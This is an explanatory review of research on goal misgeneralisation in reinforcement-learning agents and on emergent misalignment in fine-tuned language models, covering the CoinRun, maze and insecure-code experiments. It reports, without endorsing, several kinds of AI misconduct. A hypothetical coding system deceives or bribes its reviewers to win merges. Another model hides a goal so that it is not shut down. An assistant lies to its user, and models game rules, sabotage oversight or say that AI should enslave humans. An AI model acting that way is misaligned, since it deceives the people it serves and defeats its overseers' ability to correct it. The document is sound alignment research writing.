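Shah and colleagues, whose sphere-visiting agent appeared earlier, also give a small example with numbers. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by studying her past choices. It assumes that she scores each flight with a weighted sum:

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce her choices and settles on 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes paying more and flying at night.

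| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Trip 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Trip 1 | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Trip 2, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Trip 2 | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Trip 2 | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| New trip | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New trip | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |

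On both past trips only one flight was non-stop, and both sets of weights rank it first. Suppose a new trip offers two non-stop flights, as in the last two rows. Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the general condition. Let U be the training objective and Ũ a rival objective. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected score. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every training distribution σ,

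optimal policies for U under σ = optimal policies for Ũ under σ.

They call this goal-environment ambiguity. The rival goal Ũ "substantially diverges" from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores far below the maximum on U. An agent's goal misgeneralises if it is optimal for U throughout training but, on new distributions, is optimal for Ũ and does very badly on U. An agent that merely breaks down in a new situation doesn't meet this definition, because it isn't optimal for anything there.

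They then prove a lemma about training methods that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, such a method may produce an agent that pursues the divergent goal outside training. An agent that always pursues the divergent goal also behaves optimally in training, so correct feedback cannot rule it out.

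The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods have inductive biases, which may favour either goal. The definition is also vague, because Friedl and colleagues set no threshold for "far below". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a similar gap in the 2022 definition by Langosco and colleagues, which requires "low reward" without specifying how low.

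### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few layouts.

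The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, the coin had always been at the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour. The variety of levels had made the agent's skills general, but it could not determine which of the two goals the agent learned.

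When Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin in a random place on just 2% of the levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. Randomizing the coin's place on more of the levels reduced the misses further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, which means they weren't wholly indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm, and their agent neglected the coin more completely, scoring almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

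"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor had therefore learned to favor moving right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, even though both were trained with the same correct reward.

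### Mazes, keys and a bad guide

The same study trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. Its training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether it learned the wrong goal depends on which the designers wanted.

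A third environment contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by gathering every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

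This case doesn't strictly meet the condition of identical optimal behaviour, since an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training. An agent can therefore learn a rival goal that only approximates the intended one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys gave the agent something to pursue more often than opening chests did, which may have made the rival goal easier to learn.

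The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a bad guide had even more evidence against the goal of following it. The agent's input included its recent rewards, so it received a signal each time the guide led it to a wrong sphere. An agent with the intended goal would have followed the guide until the first penalty and then explored on its own, but this one kept following. In training, the guide had always been right, so the agent had never needed to abandon one, though it had also never been rewarded for following in itself.

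Another team had built this agent for a different purpose, so it is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise without anyone planning it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of the known examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Which goal survives further training

In a 2022 blog post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, two participants in a summer school conjectured that agents usually learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. They reasoned that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce it. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

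In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how training history affects an agent's goals. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which brought the total to 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with distracting objects in some of the mazes.

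The researchers tested what each agent had learned to pursue by placing two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never belonged to a goal, and tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs.

Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

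P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.

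Earlier goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature remained weak.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises both values until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the target is 10, every feature's value starts at zero and all features have the same learning rate.

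| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already values red at 5, which is half the target value for a red cross. Training on the red cross splits the remaining 5 points equally, raising red to 7.5 and cross to 2.5, half of what cross would have reached without the earlier training. A red diamond is now worth 12.5 and a red cross 10, so this simplified agent would choose its old goal over its new one. Reversing the training order changes the result only when the goals share a feature. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their agents.

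The full model allows for agents learning some features faster than others and for features affecting one another. With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignores the order of training, 0.204 for a version that uses only the last goal, and 0.368 for random guessing. Earlier goals clearly matter, but including their order improves the predictions only slightly on average.

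The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of task, with a single run for each training sequence, so its ranking of features may not apply elsewhere. For example, the agent in Langosco's maze followed colour over shape. Brown and Young were motivated partly by language models, which also train in several stages, but they did not test them.

### Do these agents have goals or only habits?

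Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour to avoid a dispute over whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or only a habit of running to the right. In their usage, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or wants anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defends describing AI agents as having goals because it helps predict what they will do.

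Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test that compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's path. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is a "device" that reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. It gave 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

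Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that walks towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese or simply an end to its hunger. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They are right that limited observations can't single out one goal, and designers face the same ambiguity when they train an agent. But an experiment can still rule out particular goals, as the walk-through wall did. A designer who needs to know whether an agent will go for the coin doesn't need a complete account of its goals.

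Studies of the networks themselves give better evidence against the idea that agents have only habits. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco's maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always near the upper right corner. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while predictions based on three distances, such as the distance to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

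The researchers found that 11 of the 128 groups of units midway through the network tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the activity of these groups with activity recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing one of 32,768 values was often enough to send the agent to a chosen spot, though not to every spot.

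The agent seems to have had at least two goals, and its surroundings affected which one it pursued. Neither a fixed habit of heading for the corner nor a single fixed goal explains these results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports stronger evidence from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. An agent with no built-in planning method had learned to form internal plans, and when the researchers altered those plans, its actions changed.

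*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers how an advanced AI could be dangerous even if it runs on many competing rules of thumb. Training would select these rules because they are useful for reaching goals, so some might be harmful, such as a rule to gain power over others.

A more serious challenge comes from evidence that language models often fail inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

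error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and includes variance if its wrong answers vary. Researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to fail more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

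This is a good reason not to assume that every failure has a goal behind it. But the study measured finished models on standard tests and did not examine training that is consistent with two different goals. CoinRun's training is consistent with two goals, and the agent failed in the same way in level after level.

### How ambiguity leads to harm, and why skill can make it worse

Shah and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI system to write software. The way this ends in harm can be set out in five steps:

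1. Human programmers review the system's proposed changes and click "merge" to accept the good ones. Their feedback is accurate.
2. "Write useful changes" and "get people to click merge" require the same behaviour, because good work is the only way the system can get its changes accepted.
3. Training strengthens whatever produces this behaviour. Which goal the system learns depends on its inductive bias and earlier training.
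4. The situation changes, or the system becomes capable enough to find another way to get clicks, such as deceiving or bribing the reviewers.
5. The two goals now call for different actions. If the system has learned to seek clicks, it deceives the reviewers, and their real wishes matter to it only if they affect the number of clicks.

In the original story, the system steals billions of dollars to pay for the bribes, though nobody involved has bad intentions or gives it wrong feedback. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

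Langosco and colleagues note that incompetent agents cause only accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. An agent's skill can also create the situation in which its goal diverges from the intended one. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave more of them standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

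Something similar happened in a game where monsters chased the agent. The agent trained on short games, where collecting shields made sense because monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, instead of gathering the apples that earned points.

### Knowing what the designers want

These game-playing agents had little chance of working out what their designers wanted. A language model has learned a great deal about people from its training text, so it might recognise that a player is supposed to get the coin. Such knowledge could make the intended goal easier to learn, as other kinds of pretraining can, but a model can know what its designers want without acting on it.

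Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has learned to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends. During a pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant understands the request but tries to talk her into meeting at a restaurant, falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Its knowledge of what Alice wants helps it choose its arguments.

This example is imaginary, but experiments have found a similar gap. The models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) sometimes acknowledged a game's rules in their written reasoning and then broke them. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This is loophole exploitation rather than goal misgeneralisation, but it shows that knowing the rules isn't enough to make a model follow them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a different problem, in which some apparently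 safe behaviour came from models misunderstanding their task.

Something irrelevant can also distract a language model that has explicit instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key distracted it without replacing its goal. In a separate analysis, the researchers could recover the goal's approximate location from the model's internal activity. They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's goals, because an agent may fail because it lacks ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave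 well when that is useful.

Friedl and colleagues explain why more knowledge doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to report either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude. The two answers differ only when the code contains a flaw the engineer would miss. A knowledgeable model might spot the flaw and also predict that the engineer would not, so it could use its knowledge to pursue either goal equally well.

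They prove that correct feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training and the training method doesn't favour one equally capable model over another. If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes during training, a model that maximises its training score must learn to reproduce them.

An agent with more knowledge can also pursue an unintended goal that a simple agent could not. Shah and colleagues describe a model that has a goal its designers would reject and has learned that they would shut it down if it revealed that goal. Such a model behaves well throughout training, just as a model with the intended goal would.

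## Language models that draw a broad lesson from narrow fine-tuning

A language model takes questions on any subject, so a lesson it draws from a few thousand examples on one subject can change its answers on many others. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful answers on one narrow subject also gives them on others. Models also draw broad lessons from harmless examples, such as outdated names for birds.

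### The insecure-code experiment

The effect became widely known through an experiment first released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. The researchers removed all mention of security from the requests.

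As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. Surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when the researchers asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In some answers, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans. In others, it praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored.

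A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Studies in this field usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

The rate depends heavily on the model. It rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and was much lower with GPT-3.5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

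The training examples fit at least two rules: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user, whatever the request". No example shows the assistant behaving well on another subject, so nothing in the dataset contradicts the broader rule. The examples therefore leave open how the model will behave outside programming, though this alone doesn't explain why a model would learn the broader rule.

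### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained several groups of comparison models, each to test a simpler explanation. They trained the first group in nearly the same way, but with secure code in the answers. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.

For the second control, the researchers used jailbreak tuning, a known way of removing safeguards by fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests. The resulting models complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment on innocent questions, while the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. These findings answer one objection in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published alongside the article. A reviewer found the broad misalignment unsurprising because earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's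 internal activity controls whether it refuses, so narrow training might switch off refusals everywhere. But a model that had only stopped refusing would not recommend violence to someone who hadn't asked for it.

The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The assistant's answers were the same in both datasets, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply. Inserting a flaw without telling the user suggests malice or carelessness, but supplying one that a teacher requested is helpful.

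A reviewer proposed a less psychological reading, in which mentioning a class acts as a strong contextual cue that overrides whatever else the model learned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later gave this some support. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the security-class data and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The innocent request in the training data seems to have confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to similar contexts without removing it. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test, so the original conclusion, which was based on GPT-4o, holds up better for that model.

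Another experiment used numbers instead of code. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and asked it to continue sequences of numbers, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences. Many contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions were phrased in the format of the training data. Sequences from a model with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect. The effect is therefore not limited to training on code. Format also mattered for the insecure-code models, which gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply as code.

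A last possibility is that the effect comes from safety training, which gives a model detailed examples of good behaviour that fine-tuning might then reverse. To test this, the team fine-tuned a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. The fine-tuned models answered every question with code, so the team placed each question inside a template for a small web application. The model trained on insecure code then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the one trained on secure code did not. A reviewer objected that the template is very close to the training data. This similarity could have raised the rate, but many of the answers urged users to hurt themselves or others, which is a different problem from insecure code.

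Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) provide better evidence on this point in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a version of GPT-4o that could hold an ordinary conversation but had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on bad examples misaligned it about as much as it misaligned the standard version.

### Bad advice about medicine, money and sport

Insecure code was poorly suited to studying the effect. When the open Qwen coding model was fine-tuned on it, only about 6% of answers were misaligned, and about a third of all answers were incoherent. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues built three better-suited datasets, in which an assistant answers ordinary questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much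 as 40%, and they add in their reply to the reviewers that coherence stayed above 95%. The effect appeared in chat models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

One of the eight standard questions asks how to make money quickly, and a model trained on risky financial advice could answer it badly without having learned anything broader. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts an answer only if it meets the usual two conditions and also falls outside the subject of the training data. Results on other questions suggest that most of the effect remains after this correction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions from outside the training subjects and sampled eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the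 financial model 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues widened the range to eight subjects, covering health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers misaligned it to a similar degree whatever the subject, while training it on correct answers did not misalign it. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, partly because models trained on obvious errors tended to give absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers excluded from the scores as incoherent.

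They also produced the same effect without showing a model any bad answers. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate replies. The model wrote its own replies and received only a score for each, but it became misaligned on other subjects too.

The authors' reply to *Nature*'s reviewers collects rates from a further 2025 study by Chua and colleagues:

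| Model | Medical | Legal | Security | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 40% | 51% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 5% | 14% | not given |

The two models differ more from each other than either does from one subject to the next.

### Which models and which data are most susceptible

The broadest comparison so far dates from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings. The datasets covered subjects such as law, science and car repair, along with bad habits such as flattery. Instead of asking eight questions, the researchers used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They removed items that shared a subject with the training data and measured each behaviour's increase as a share of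 the room it had to grow:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A behaviour that rises from 0% to 50% of answers has a shift of 0.5, and so does one that rises from 60% to 80%. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
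| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

This table shows no clear relation between size and susceptibility, and the two newest models shifted least, whereas earlier work had suggested that larger and newer models are more susceptible. It is still too early to conclude that new models are immune. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Gemma-4-31B still shifted a good deal on deception, though the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of those tests before fine-tuning, which makes the shift look larger than the change in the raw rate. Ministral's high score may partly reflect poorer answers instead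 of worse conduct, because the model lost some general ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the figures would vary between runs.

Comparison models trained on good answers to the same questions barely shifted at all, which confirms the earlier controls on a much larger scale.

How far misalignment spreads after narrow fine-tuning seems to depend more on the task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to make 12 narrow datasets. They fine-tuned a model on each and tested it on all 12 combinations. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model trained to tutor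 badly in medicine would be a greater risk as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical texts. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could set the similarity of subjects and tasks exactly.

### Bird names from the nineteenth century

Models can also draw a broad lesson from harmless examples. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then often answered as if it were still the nineteenth century. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

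The rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" both fit all 208 bird-name examples, because every example is about birds. A single modern answer to a question about another subject, such as telephones, would have fit only the first rule.

Other datasets had similar effects. A model trained on the former German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic came to answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

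Fine-tuning on individually harmless examples can also teach a model a harmful lesson. The team wrote 90 questions and answers about personal details, such as a favourite composer, that match Adolf Hitler's biography but don't individually identify him. The fine-tuned model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checks examples one at a time would have little basis for removing these.

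The researchers repeated some of these experiments on open models, so the results are not unique to GPT-4.1. They don't offer a way to predict which broad lesson a model will learn from a given dataset, and they doubt that a general theory will be easy to find.

### Economics answers that shift political views

Fine-tuning on bird names is unusual, but a company might well fine-tune a model on answers about economics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had another AI model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and didn't mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's screening for fine-tuning data.

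The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version and tested it with 500 questions on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits. A judge scored every answer on a political scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers measured the shift as the change in average score after fine-tuning. Across subjects other than economics, the right-leaning model moved 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning model moved 0.168 to the left. Both also shifted on some everyday subjects, such as food and holidays, but hardly at all on questions chosen to have no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

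The balanced answers also shifted the model, leaving it somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so what counts as "balanced" depends on the starting point.

Some of the changes were more serious than a change of tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left views. A shift to the right alone would not obviously produce both increases, so the model may also have become more likely to take extreme positions in general.

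Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the prompt. On economics, the prompt produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, it usually shifted the answers in the same direction, but by much less. A developer could use this method to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute, though a small shift from the prompt doesn't guarantee a small shift after training.

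In another test, the models answered questions about literal directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right-hand" option (right, clockwise or starboard) 47% of the time overall, the right-leaning model 54% and the left-leaning model 42%. Fine-tuning did not change the choice between east and west, so this effect may come from the word "right" and its associations rather than from any political outlook.

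The main result is weaker elsewhere. In the open model Gemma-3-12B, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

### Inconsistent behaviour and unreliable judges

One of *Nature*'s reviewers doubted that a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time had learned a "misaligned persona", since the behaviour appeared in a minority of conversations and at a setting that makes a model's answers more random. The reviewer also noted that on a longer set of 48 questions fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied that the effect persisted in new tests at less random settings, and that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often on the longer set. They also argued that advice to commit suicide is serious even if it occurs only a few percent of the time.

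The reply justifies concern about the answers but doesn't show that the model has a stable character or goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation for that reason. The CoinRun agent repeatedly headed for the end of the level, whereas a model fine-tuned on insecure code may give both a cruel answer and a kind one to the same question.

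Nearly all of these rates depend on one language model judging another. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored a fixed set of answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless material and found misaligned answers at rates of 5.88% for unpopular tastes in art and 4.52% for crude jokes about bodily functions.

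Their criticism undermines comparisons between studies and makes any rate of a few percent hard to interpret. It weakens the main finding less, because a lenient or strict judge can't by itself explain a gap between 20% and zero when the same judge scored both models. Several later studies also took precautions. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge and themselves read samples of the answers. Domingues and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges from different companies. Graham and colleagues had three other models rescore the political answers, two of them from companies other than OpenAI, which made the original judge. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99, and multiple-choice questions that needed no judge showed the same pattern.

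### What counts as misalignment

The reviewers also objected to the name "emergent misalignment". One called misalignment "not a particularly well-defined term" and asked the authors to drop "emergent", which has a different meaning in the study of complex systems. Another asked them to separate models that harm people as a means to another goal from models for which harm is the goal. The authors kept the name because other papers already used it, but they distinguished more clearly between misuse, where a person directs a model to do harm, and misalignment, where the model does harm unprompted.

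Even with that line, the original scoring could put a wish for more power, a sexist remark and a recommendation to rob a bank in the same category. Wang and colleagues narrowed the definition to malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a mere wish for power no longer counts.

Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over their eight open models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics also produced a rate of zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model has changed, though it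 is a fair guide to how much the model has changed overall. A rate of zero doesn't show that fine-tuning was harmless.

### Would this happen with realistic data?

Few developers would knowingly train a model only on insecure code. A reviewer pointed out that a realistic dataset might accidentally contain a small share of bad examples, and the authors agreed that the risk is low when developers choose their data carefully.

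Experiments with mixed data partly support this. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code caused broad misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples were bad, while medical advice did so at 25%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one was clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

These results may be too reassuring, because they come from questions that look nothing like the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on recipes in which only the fish dishes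 were dangerous answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The ordinary examples contradicted the lesson "be harmful everywhere" but not "be harmful when the conversation resembles the bad examples".

Mixing also reduced political shifts unevenly. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data to their economics answers, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original model in all ten political categories. The right-leaning model differed significantly in only two.

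These studies are also less realistic because most of their training data came from other language models. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Models trained on real coding tasks that they could pass by cheating deceived and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned.

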